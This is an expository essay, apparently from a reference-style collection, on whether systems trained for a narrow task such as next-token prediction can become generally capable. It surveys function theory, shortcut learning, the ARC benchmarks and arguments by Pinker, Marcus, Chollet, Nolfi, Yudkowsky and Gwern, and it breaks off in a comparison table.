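# The Argument from Design-Goal Mismatch: Can Training for a Narrow Task Produce General Capability?

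## The argument and its terms

The argument from design-goal mismatch concludes that a machine built or trained for one narrow task cannot be competent across many unlike tasks, because nobody designed it to be. People mostly apply it to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers train a language model on text to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and sceptics think that this training task limits what the finished model can do. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for instance, granted that OpenAI's model GPT-3 was superb at "its designed-in goal of extrapolating text". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published Pinker's essay with a reply in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022).

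The name is a label for a family of arguments, not an established term. The closest argument in philosophy is what Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call etiological debunking, which uses facts about a system's causal history to block the inference from its behaviour to a mental capacity behind it. These facts may concern how engineers trained the system or how it computes its outputs. They may make the capacity superfluous (prediction already explains the text, so there is no need to suppose a belief as well) or exclude it (such a history could not have produced understanding). Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of debunking, and the design-goal argument is closest to the kind that excludes a capacity because of how the system was trained. But debunkers usually accept the behaviour and dispute what lies behind it, whereas the design-goal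 argument is about whether the system can do the tasks at all. Whether a system translates French well, for example, is a separate question from whether it understands French.

### The premises

For a system S, the argument runs:

1. S's makers built or trained it for task T.
2. T is narrow.
3. Systems do not gain abilities much wider than the task their makers built them for.
4. So S is not generally capable.

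General capability means competence across many different kinds of task, including tasks nobody prepared the system for. It comes in degrees, but any useful degree of it covers much more than a narrow task, so the conclusion follows, and anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Premise 1 seems to be a straightforward historical fact, and premise 2 depends on how one describes T. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, a generalisation about how things get made.

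In the strong version of the argument, premise 3 means that such a gain never happens. In the weak version, it means that such gains are rare, and the conclusion becomes "S is probably not generally capable". A single system with a narrow origin and wide abilities refutes the strong version but not the weak one, which allows for exceptions.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose that one in 200 narrowly built systems turns out to be generally capable. The weak version would lead us to expect an occasional system like this. But it gives only a starting estimate, which evidence about S itself can change. Suppose S passes a test of varied tasks, and that a generally capable system is 100 times as likely to pass as a narrow one. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 199 by 100, which gives roughly 1 to 2, or a probability of about one in three. If S passes a second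 test, independent of the first and equally strong as evidence, the probability rises to about 98 per cent. So the weak version matters most before anyone has tested the system, and for abilities that are hard to test.

How much an exception counts against the weak version also depends on what the exception resembles. A surprisingly versatile neural network provides considerably more evidence about the rate of exceptions among neural networks than a surprisingly versatile kitchen tool does.

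The usual reply takes the same form:

1. S's makers built or trained it for task T.
2. T is narrow.
3. Products often do more than the task their makers built them for, and trained systems do so more than most.
4. So S may well be generally capable.

If the conclusion were "S is generally capable", the inference would fail, because "often" is not "always". Even the cautious wording doesn't establish general capability, because a system can do more than T without doing many different things. In *Artifacts and Their Functions*, the philosopher A. W. Eaton (2020) gives the example of a fork that someone uses to scrape burnt pans, which has gained one extra use. Products could often pick up extra uses and still almost never become general. A list of side uses, however long, therefore refutes only the claim that a thing can do nothing beyond its intended task. The reply supports general capability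 only if its clause about trained systems means that they gain wide abilities, not just extra ones.

### Purpose, objective and use

Eaton also discusses the cigarette lighter socket in cars, which illustrates the difference between the terms. Its *design purpose*, what its makers wanted it for, was to let drivers light cigarettes. Today its *actual use* is mostly to power portable devices, and the lighter itself has become an optional extra.

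A *training objective* is the score that training pushes a system to improve. An ordinary socket has none, but a factory might pass every socket that makes a test coil glow within fifteen seconds. This check differs from the design purpose, because a socket could pass it and still sit where no driver can reach it. A factory with no drawings could instead start from a random lump of metal and plastic, alter it slightly many thousands of times, and keep each change that makes the coil glow sooner. This second process is much closer to how a system is trained. The score shapes the product, and the makers never choose its inner workings part by part.

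A high score can have more than one cause. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests from other instructors. Perhaps the tutor reused questions and the student memorised the answers. Memorising answers is a *shortcut*, an easy method that earns a high score on the training task but fails outside it. If the practice had also made the student better at algebra, that would be *transfer*, improvement on one task caused by training on another. A high score might also come from a *world model*, an internal representation of the things and rules that produce the data. In a network trained on written records of a board game, a world model might be an internal record of where the pieces are.

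The socket was not designed to charge phones, and the factory does not check whether it can. Such an ability is a *surplus capability*, meaning something a system can do that falls outside its design purpose and its training objective as its makers described them.

Two descriptions of surplus capabilities are easily confused. An ability is *unaimed* if no one tried to produce it, and *unforeseen* if no one expected it. The carmakers were not trying to make a phone charger, so that ability is unaimed. It was not necessarily unforeseen, since an electrician could have predicted that other devices would run off the same current. In the imaginary factory, an ability could be unforeseen even though the check selected for it. If thicker contacts make the coil glow sooner, the check favours sockets that can carry a heavy load, whether or not anybody notices. So when a trained system does something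 new, the fact that nobody expected it is poor evidence that nothing in the training produced it.

### What a thing is for and what it does

Philosophers have long disagreed about what it means for something to have a function, and two of their accounts are directly relevant to premise 1. Ruth Millikan compares them in *Biofunctions* (2021).

Her own notion, which she introduced in 1984, is *proper function*. It applies to things that come from a line of copies. Roughly, a thing's proper function is whatever its ancestors did that helps to explain why the copying continued. Hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is a heart's proper function. Because the definition depends on a thing's history, it also covers things that fail, so a deaf ear still has hearing as its proper function. A new invention has no ancestors, so Millikan adds *derived* proper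 functions, which come from the maker's intention. For example, a newly invented can opener has the function of opening cans even if it can't open one.

The other notion comes from Robert Cummins, in *Functional analysis* (1975). It concerns how a system works and leaves aside why its parts are there. A part's *system function* is what it contributes to whichever of the system's capacities one chooses to analyse. Millikan gives the example of a washing machine, which someone could analyse for its capacity to clean clothes, to rattle the dishes in the cupboard or to warm the room. The machine's purpose is to clean clothes, but the same kind of analysis works for all three capacities.

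Beth Preston accepts both proper functions and system functions for artefacts. In her example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry reports, the proper function of a plate is to hold food. Plates also have real system functions, such as serving as saucers under potted plants or, when stacked, pressing the water out of tofu.

Proper functions can change. According to Eaton, breeders originally selected the basset hound's long ears for trapping scent, but now maintain them because people find them sweet. This is an example of *exaptation*, the use of a trait or product for something other than what selection or design produced it for. Similarly, supplying power became a proper function of the car socket once carmakers kept fitting it because drivers wanted power. Premise 1 can therefore be true of a product but false of its successor.

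A thing can have a purpose it cannot fulfil, like a fertility talisman, or an ability that is not its purpose, like a steel belt buckle that can stop a bullet. Use can also differ from purpose. Eaton cites a survey in which only one paper clip in ten ever held papers together, though holding papers is still what paper clips are for. Premise 1 states a purpose, or proper function, while the conclusion denies an ability, so premise 1 cannot establish the conclusion on its own, however detailed it is. Premise 3 has to connect them, and it is an empirical claim. A thing's history is still evidence about its abilities, because selection for a task explains why the thing can do that task, and it is fair to ask for some other explanation of an ability that nobody selected for.

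Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, invoke the management theorist Stafford Beer's slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". Taken literally, the slogan blocks the design-goal argument by definition, because every ability a system shows becomes part of its purpose. A serious drawback is that it also erases the difference between a broken can opener and a paperweight.

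*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a kind of selection, in which the function of a particular setting of the network's internal numbers is its role in improving the training score. The comparison with evolution is imperfect, since training, unlike random mutation, moves the numbers in a direction that improves the score. Treating training as selection complicates the use of proper function, because a language model can then have one purpose from its makers' intentions and another from its training. Millikan thinks this is normal, since biological traits usually have a series of proper functions, some immediate and some remote, and none of them is *the* function of the trait.

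### How engineers train a language model

Training starts with *next-token prediction*, in a stage called pre-training. The network receives a stretch of text from a very large collection and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then looks up the token that did come next and computes a penalty, the *loss*, equal to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that token. At *p* = 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at *p* = 0.01 it is about 4.6. An algorithm called gradient descent works out how each of the network's internal numbers, its *weights*, affected the loss and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. This process repeats over an enormous number of tokens, without anyone programming in rules of grammar or facts about the world.

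To produce text, the software picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. "Next-token prediction" therefore names both a way of training and a way of producing output. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues for separating them, because the network always continues genuine text during training but continues its own text in use.

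A network that has only been through this stage makes a poor assistant. The journalist Kelsey Piper tried one, OpenAI's small, old GPT-2, for *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026). She asked who was president in 1880, and the model continued her sentence with an invented clause about a president resigning under fire. When she added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, it continued that text too, producing a story about a Mrs. Taylor.

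The next stage, *fine-tuning*, trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a chatbot, the examples pair instructions with good responses. The penalty is often the same as before, but the text now demonstrates the behaviour the company wants.

In *reinforcement learning*, engineers reward outcomes instead of showing the model the right answer. The model writes a whole response, the response is scored, and training makes the token choices in high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from human preferences. Zimmerman and colleagues say that method is meant to reduce the dominance of the next-token objective, though they add that the objective usually remains prominent. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often check the answer and supply the score. Companies use this kind of training heavily for what they sell as reasoning models, which write out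 long "chains of thought" before answering. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) disputes the label, arguing that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit what such networks compute.

Training in stages makes it harder to say what T is. A finished chatbot still emits one token at a time, but predicting the next token of existing text was the objective for only part of its training, and its makers wanted a useful assistant. Piper credits the later stages with almost all of the intelligent behaviour people see. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) replies to the sceptics without relying on those stages. It distinguishes the task that shaped a system from what goes on inside it.

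Premise 2 is open to dispute even for pre-training alone. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting the next token after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and that completing a syllogism about Socrates is a logic problem. They argue that next-token prediction on a broad collection of text is a very general description that covers many different tasks. They conclude that such training does not rule out a model learning to reason, though a given model may fail to learn this from its training examples.

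## The case that narrow training yields narrow ability

The best defence of premise 3, that systems do not gain abilities much wider than their task, rests on how training works and has little to do with what anyone intended. Defenders argue that training favours the easiest way of scoring well, which is rarely a general one. They can point to several famous machines that excelled at one thing and gained almost no ability beyond it.

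### The first-step fallacy

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes four fallacies that lead people, including experts, to make overconfident predictions about AI. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence, so that every advance on a particular task brings general AI nearer. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. His brother, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, called it the *first-step fallacy*, a term he borrowed from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

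A gain on a narrow task may be real and measurable without leading to general ability. A monkey that climbs a tree gets a few metres closer to the moon, but finding taller trees will never get it there, and climbing contributes nothing to rocketry. Mitchell gives examples of people treating narrow gains as steps toward general ability. Commentators hailed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM described its quiz-playing system Watson in similar terms, and GPT-3 was called a "step toward general intelligence". Dreyfus thought that common sense had always been the obstacle on this supposed path.

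Because the fallacy is an error of inference, pointing it out removes a reason to expect general ability from narrow training but doesn't show that such training will fail to produce it. We know that a monkey can't reach the moon by climbing trees because we know how tall trees are and how far away the moon is. Nobody has comparable figures for next-token prediction. Mitchell herself wrote in 2021 that researchers still disagreed about whether bigger networks and more data could produce understanding or something more fundamental was missing. To show that trained systems stay narrow, the sceptic also needs to explain why training on one task should produce so little else.

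### Why one measure buys one skill

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argues in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* that if you optimise a single measure of success, you will get what you measured but do worse on whatever the measure left out. He calls this the *shortcut rule*. In 2009, for example, Netflix ran a contest with a $1 million prize for the best score at recommending films. The company never used the winning system because it was too complicated and needed too much computing power. The contestants competed on accuracy alone, so they had no reason to make the system cheap to run or easy to maintain.

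The rule covers two different effects. The first is a trade-off, as when the Netflix contestants sacrificed simplicity because extra complexity made their predictions more accurate. The second applies to a wide ability that need not conflict with the measured one, where the rule implies only that optimisation doesn't favour the wide ability unless it helps the score. Premise 3 depends on the second effect, and the Netflix story is not much evidence for it.

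In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that narrow training yields narrow ability. He distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. People treat skill as a sign of intelligence because in humans it is one. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other things. A machine's makers can instead write their own knowledge into it or give it more training data, and with enough of either it can reach any level of performance.

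To illustrate how a program can gain skill just by being given more data, Chollet describes a lookup table of video game situations, each paired with a good action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar entry and copies its action. With a thousand entries it might play badly, and with entries covering nearly everything that can happen in the game it would play superbly. But it would be no better at handling anything unfamiliar, because its way of judging similarity never changed. If someone altered the rules slightly, a human player could adapt at once, while the program would need a new table. We need to know how much prior knowledge and practice each player had, and how far the test differed from the practice, to distinguish the two. This argument doesn't depend on the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns performance averaged over every possible problem.

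In 2019 Chollet thought that existing deep-learning systems were conceptually like the lookup table. He allowed that later methods might generalise more strongly, but said that high scores alone could not show that they did. Human bodies and brains evolved for particular environments yet cope with many others, and he explains this by saying that evolution optimised for adaptability itself. On his account, then, the shortcut rule applies to tasks fixed and known in advance.

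Networks also learn shortcuts that no engineer chose. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate this with a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, a star appears at the top right or bottom left, and a moon at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would therefore give the correct answers:

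- The network could go by shape, as a person would.
- It could count white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars.
- It could go by position.

Training rewards correct answers, and all three rules produce them, so nothing in the pictures identifies shape as the rule the network's makers intended.

The researchers first test the finished network on new pictures that follow the same pattern, and it does very well. This is the usual test in machine learning, and by this standard the network has learned to recognise stars. When the researchers move the shapes to other positions, the network does no better than guessing, because it has been relying on position.

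Networks trained on real photographs and scans have failed in the same way. A classifier that seems to recognise cows may rely on the grass around them and fail when the cow is somewhere else. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. It could then make fairly good predictions from that hospital's pneumonia rate, without learning much about pneumonia itself.

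Geirhos and colleagues add that enlarging a dataset does not remove these opportunities, since large collections also have systematic biases. But the star-and-moon failure depended on details of the set-up. They note that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut. Placing the shapes at random in the training pictures would also have prevented it. Shortcut learning therefore supports premise 3 most strongly when the task has a simple solution that the network can learn, but it does not establish that every narrow task has one.

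### Champions at one game

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible sequences of moves. Before computers played chess well, many researchers thought that the game required the whole range of human reasoning. Allen Newell, a pioneer of computer science and psychology, wrote in 1973 that chess involves planning, evaluation, perception and several kinds of learning, as it does when people play. According to Chollet, neither Deep Blue nor what its builders had learned carried over to anything except similar board games.

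Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, whose questions cover many subjects. *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence*, a forum post, argues that AI researchers of earlier decades would have expected a winner to need general intelligence. Watson won with a lot of data and some clever algorithms instead.

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned to play board games at a superhuman level, but Chollet wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, neither it nor its predecessor AlphaGo had any application outside board games. Even within a single game, a trained system could be narrow. OpenAI Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years, but it could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

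*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post from 2014, argues from this history that anyone who had an estimate in 1956 of how feasible general AI was should since have lowered it. The post also gives a simple model in which specialists are the better choice. In the model, an intelligence has social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and its overall power is the product of the three scores. If intelligences with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build, their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised one is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores penalises lopsided designs.

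The weak point is the assumption of equal effort, which the post offers only as a possibility. One commenter objected that if specialists required less effort, evolution should have produced many species adapted to particular kinds of intellectual work. Instead it produced humans, who can learn chemical engineering or programming.

The history of champion game-playing machines gives good reason to distrust intuitions about which tasks need general intelligence, but it is weaker evidence about language models. Deep Blue's engineers programmed its method directly, and DeepMind trained AlphaZero on games with fixed rules. Neither system received material about other subjects, so the fact that a chess program never learned French is little evidence about what a network trained on French novels, chess commentary and tax law can learn.

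### Pinker and Marcus on language models

Steven Pinker and the psychologist Gary Marcus both made this case against language models. In a 2022 letter to Aaronson, reproduced on Pinker's website, Pinker contrasted what GPT-3 was designed to do, which is extrapolate text, with the main goal of human language, which is to express and perceive intentions. He argued that GPT-3 had no way to take in or produce intentions, and that this was why nobody was using it to answer email or write legal briefs, except to demonstrate how well it could imitate them. He doubted that larger versions would stop making the mistakes of smaller ones, though he admitted that such networks had already proved his intuitions about their abilities wrong.

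Pinker's practical evidence soon went out of date, as people now routinely use language models to write emails and draft legal documents. He could reply that companies have since trained their models to follow instructions, so extrapolating text is no longer the only goal they are designed for. He could then keep his description of GPT-3, but he would also have to accept that a system that started with this narrow goal was not limited to it.

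He also objects that "general intelligence" is a meaningless concept, because a strategy is intelligent only relative to a goal and an environment. For example, the best way to win a basketball game is a stupid way to lose one on purpose. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will build better and better gadgets but never an all-purpose mind. This is a good objection to the idea of a power that can solve any problem. But competence across many different tasks doesn't require such a power, and people can test for that competence by setting the tasks.

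Marcus tested GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in 2020. He praised its fluency and its ability to stick to a topic, then gave it sentences to complete about where a speaker grew up and which language they spoke fluently. It correctly matched Athens with Greek, Rome with Italian and Shanghai with Mandarin. Marcus then tried five smaller places, which he presumed were rarer in the training text, and only one answer fitted the pattern. For a speaker from the Greek island of Mykonos, for example, GPT-2 answered Creole.

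GPT-2 also did badly at simple reasoning. It gave a total of five trophies when one was added to a table that held two, and 24 cookies for four plates with one cookie on each. Its answers also varied between attempts, giving Greek, Latin or "Coptic Arabic" as the language a man from Delphi most likely spoke. Its accuracy was about 20.6 per cent on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had introduced the previous December.

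Marcus was responding partly to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had said that a machine that could predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that prediction is only one component of comprehension, since people often understand a sentence even when its next word surprises them. He added that predicting that the trophy sentence continues with a number is different from working out what happened to the trophies, which he thought GPT-2 could not do.

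The trophy test illustrates this difference poorly, though, because "three" is both the correct answer and the better prediction. A model that outputs "five" has done badly at its training task. Sutskever's claim was about a perfect predictor, and GPT-2's poor prediction in this case can't show that a model which predicted well would still be unable to keep track of objects.

The main reply to Pinker and Marcus is that later models passed many such tests and also did much harder things. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions in passing that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

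Success on a published test question can be misleading. Soon after its release, ChatGPT would answer that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. Chollet's textbook explains that the internet contains many copies of the trick question in which both weigh one kilo. Developers later fixed this error, and the book says that more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing such failures and writing better answers. A later model might pass because someone corrected that particular mistake. Such corrections can't explain the solution to an open problem, since nobody had an answer to supply. But Chollet wants tests on tasks that neither the system nor its developers could have prepared for, and mathematics is a familiar kind of task.

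### Tests of unfamiliar tasks

Chollet published a test of this kind, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1), with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none requires language or acquired knowledge.

For several years the results supported Chollet. According to his textbook, developers scaled up base language models about 50,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, but scores on the test rose only from zero to around 10 per cent. He expects his readers to score above 95 per cent easily.

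In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 per cent at about $200 per puzzle, and 88 per cent at more than $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet accepted that it showed signs of genuine fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He credited *test-time adaptation*, in which a system searches for a solution or continues learning while it works on the problem. In January 2025, Chollet added that passing the test "says rather little about how intelligent your system is", as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog.

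Systems have since caught up with his harder versions too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal. At its launch, Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* described it as a test that humans can master but most AI systems cannot.

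GPT-5.6 Sol initially scored poorly on these games. OpenAI then tripled its score by letting the model retain its earlier reasoning and condensing the record of long games, so at least part of the poor score came from how the testers ran it. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in one with features like those OpenAI had used. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize also found that it summarised unfamiliar games as logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking what was happening, which the lookup table could not do.

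A sceptic can apply the shortcut rule to Chollet's own tests, since a prize for high scores leads people to build systems to get them. The coding agents in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) use an open language model and scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder did not train them on the test games, but he designed the system for these contests and attributes its scores to many complementary choices in design and training. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry, that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. This objection is weaker for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, though it would regain some force if OpenAI had trained the model on many similar games.

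Chollet has narrowed his claim more than he has changed it. In 2019 he applied it to deep-learning models in general, but in his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) he applied it to pre-training, which he said "has plateaued on true generalization". In his textbook, he still denies that any path leads from a collection of task-specific skills to general intelligence, which is firmer than his 2019 phrase "no clear path". But reasoning models such as o3 also began with next-token prediction. If o3 has some fluid intelligence, that narrow first stage did not prevent it, even if that stage alone was not enough. Accepting this is a substantial concession for anyone who uses next-token prediction to argue that a finished chatbot must be narrow.

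Critics might complain that defenders of this view set a new test whenever a machine passes the old one. ARC Prize does this openly, saying that its benchmarks have to advance as AI does because they measure the remaining gap between AI and human learning. Chollet had already answered the complaint in 2019, arguing that the intelligence behind a chess program is in the engineer's work and not in the program, so people who refuse to call the program intelligent are not changing their standard. This reply is reasonable for Deep Blue but harder to apply to a model that works out the rules of a new game for itself.

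Chollet can still object that these systems are inefficient, since efficiency is central to his definition of intelligence. The gap in computing costs is closing quickly. GPT-6 Astra's whole run at 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000, less than a single ARC-AGI-1 puzzle cost with o3 at its most expensive setting. The gap in experience is much greater. By Pinker's estimate, GPT-3 learned from about half a trillion words, which would take someone 10,000 years to say aloud without stopping, while children become fairly good at language after three years. By Chollet's definition, needing so much experience makes a system less intelligent. But premise 3 is about the range of a system's abilities, which can be wide even if the system learned them inefficiently.

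## The case that a narrow task can yield wide ability

Under Chollet's shortcut rule, training on one measure improves a wide ability only if that ability helps the score. Opponents of premise 3 think predicting text meets this condition repeatedly. A model that has to predict physics lectures, court judgments and detective stories will do better if it knows some physics, law and psychology, so training may build those abilities even though nobody made them a goal.

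### Skills that prediction needs

Stefano Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, describes language models as acquiring skills indirectly. Training directly rewards a network for predicting the next word, but to predict it accurately, the network has to understand the text so far, which requires skills such as keeping track of objects and working out what people want.

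In one of Nolfi's examples, which resembles a scene from a text adventure game, an open chest contains only an old key, and the player picks up the key. In the next sentence the player could unlock a door or drop an apple, but couldn't take an apple out of the chest, because the chest is now empty, though the text doesn't state this. A model that tracks the chest's contents can give the impossible sentence a low probability, which leaves more probability for the sentences that do occur. Its average loss will be slightly lower than that of a model that has only learned that chests and apples appear in the same stories.

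Dialogue is harder to predict. A character who was out of the room when the money disappeared will talk as if it were still there, so the model has to separate what happened from what each character knows. Psychologists test this ability in people with false-belief tasks. Nolfi cites a study in which GPT-4 solved 95 per cent of 40 such tasks, though other studies found that models did not always match human performance.

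He adds that skills learned this way tend to work together. Knowing a fact lowers the loss only if the model can connect it with the many ways people write about it, so training teaches the model to use factual knowledge and language together. This is why people can get facts out of a language model by asking in ordinary English. Being able to combine skills also matters for general capability, since separate skills would be of little use on an unfamiliar task.

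The same thing happens outside language. When researchers selected groups of robots for how well they foraged, the robots developed a way of communicating, and a robotic hand trained on the Rubik's cube learned to rotate and shift objects dexterously. In both cases, though, the new skill was closely related to the rewarded one, and Nolfi concedes that training is less likely to produce a skill the more indirectly that skill is linked to the rewarded task. He therefore finds it surprising that next-word prediction produces complex cognitive skills, and he offers three features of the task to explain it.

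The first of Nolfi's three features is that the prediction error is very informative. Nolfi claims that any improvement in the system's skills lowers the error and any loss of skill raises it. This is too strong as a general claim about training. The network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position had a very low error but had learned nothing about shape. The error becomes informative about a skill only when the data include enough cases where the shortcut and the real skill give different answers, so Nolfi's first feature depends on another of the three, the quantity of text available for training.

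The remaining feature is that written language is fairly predictable. When a robot handles physical objects, a tiny difference in its grip can grow into a large one a few seconds later, which limits how well anything could predict the outcome. Words on a page don't behave like this. Nolfi's claim covers only the written or spoken words, not language as a whole. The advantage shrinks when the model continues its own text, because an early mistake can then affect everything after it.

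Nolfi published this explanation after the abilities were known, and it gives no way to calculate when a link is too indirect. It does help explain where premise 3 holds and where it fails. We should expect a text predictor to be reliable at grammar, good at common facts and less reliable at other skills the more rarely they affect the next word. Nolfi also expects these abilities to stay within the range of human writers, which others dispute.

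### The physics professor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, take the same reasoning much further in *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*. They imagine an online transcript of a student interviewing a physics professor. The professor thinks silently before answering a question, so the transcript includes the answer but none of the thinking. To predict the answer, a system would have to predict how the professor understood the question, what physics they knew and how they would apply it. If the answer is new, there is no earlier copy to memorise. They conclude that a system able to predict it the first time it appears must be able to reason about new physics at least as well as the professor.

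If a predictor were this good, the conclusion would be hard to avoid. A lucky guess could match one answer, but matching a long series of them would require physics. The example doesn't show whether training on text ever produces such a predictor, which matters because premise 3 is a claim about what training produces.

An earlier essay by Yudkowsky gives a good reason to doubt that a system will gain every ability its training text demands. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he imagines a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by the two prime numbers that multiply to make it. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, while a system predicting it from left to right has to find the factors, which is vastly harder. The same is true of a list of hashes, scrambled codes that a computer can easily produce from a piece of text but cannot feasibly turn back into it. Yudkowsky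 uses these examples to show that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, and *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same point with doctors' notes. But Yudkowsky also grants that GPT "obviously" won't succeed with primes of any significant size, even though it trains on such text.

One likely reason physics differs from a hash function is that a partial understanding of physics improves a model's predictions. A model that knows only that dropped objects fall will predict some answers better than a model that doesn't, and one that also knows about air resistance will predict a few more. Understanding half of a good hash function improves a model's guesses by practically nothing, so gradient descent, which works by small improvements, has no slope to follow. This makes it plausible that training on text produces some understanding of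 physics, though it doesn't guarantee that small improvements will lead all the way to a professor's understanding.

The slope also becomes very shallow, as the pseudonymous writer Gwern explained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about GPT-3. Gwern measures loss in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fifty-fifty guess. A network that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common and how often spaces occur lowers this to around 5 bits, and learning which words exist lowers it to between 3 and 4. At about 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense. People score about 0.7 bits on the same task.

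Most of the improvement therefore comes from things that need no intelligence. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model with no grasp of gendered pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, this glaring error adds about 0.014 bits per character. Subtler errors, such as describing someone as dead ten sentences after calling them alive, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Similarly, grammar, jargon and a cautious academic tone would account for most of the words in the professor's answer, and the physics might decide only a handful.

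Gwern concludes from this that once a model has learned everything easy, the only errors left are those that take reasoning to fix, so a model that keeps improving has to start reasoning. But Gwern also lists ways this could fail. Learning to reason might take more text than exists, or networks far larger than anyone could build, or the model might go on absorbing facts forever without learning anything deeper. Gwern had earlier found the thesis "logically impeccable" but unconvincing, because plenty of methods achieve intelligence in theory, given a computer larger than the universe.

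GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind. It was 117 times as large as GPT-2 and had trained only on next-word prediction, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. For instance, given several English sentences with their French translations and then another English sentence, it would supply the French. Its designers had included nothing to produce this kind of learning. GPT-3 is much better evidence against premise 3 than the example of the professor, because somebody actually trained it.

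Readers of Yudkowsky's essay argued over the same gap between ideal and actual predictors. One complained that we can infer little from the lowest possible loss on a task about how low a particular system's loss will get. Another replied that Yudkowsky needed to claim only that the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a system reaches human level. I think the second reader is right about what Yudkowsky needed to claim, but a system could still stop improving early even if this weaker claim is true.

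Formal work also points to limits. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* shows that a predictor can fail even on the kind of data it was trained on, and *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) examines how much of a speaker's meaning any system could infer from text alone.

The successes of recent models don't settle the question either. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that companies now also train models to complete tasks, so when a reasoning model solves an open problem in mathematics, training on prediction can explain only part of its success.

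### The objective and the mechanism

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that sceptics confuse levels of optimisation when they treat "next-token predictor" as a complete description of a language model and infer its limits from that, as they often do. By the same reasoning, he says, humans would be mere predictors too.

His account of humans starts with evolution, which shaped the genome through survival and reproduction. The genome has no room for the words of a person's native language or their mother's face, so it supplies ways of learning instead. According to the theory of *predictive coding*, the most powerful of these works by constantly predicting what the senses will report next and adjusting the connections between neurons to make the predictions better. Alexander sets this beside the way companies make language models:

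| Level | Human | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the learning process | Evolution, through reproduction | Companies, in pursuit of profit |
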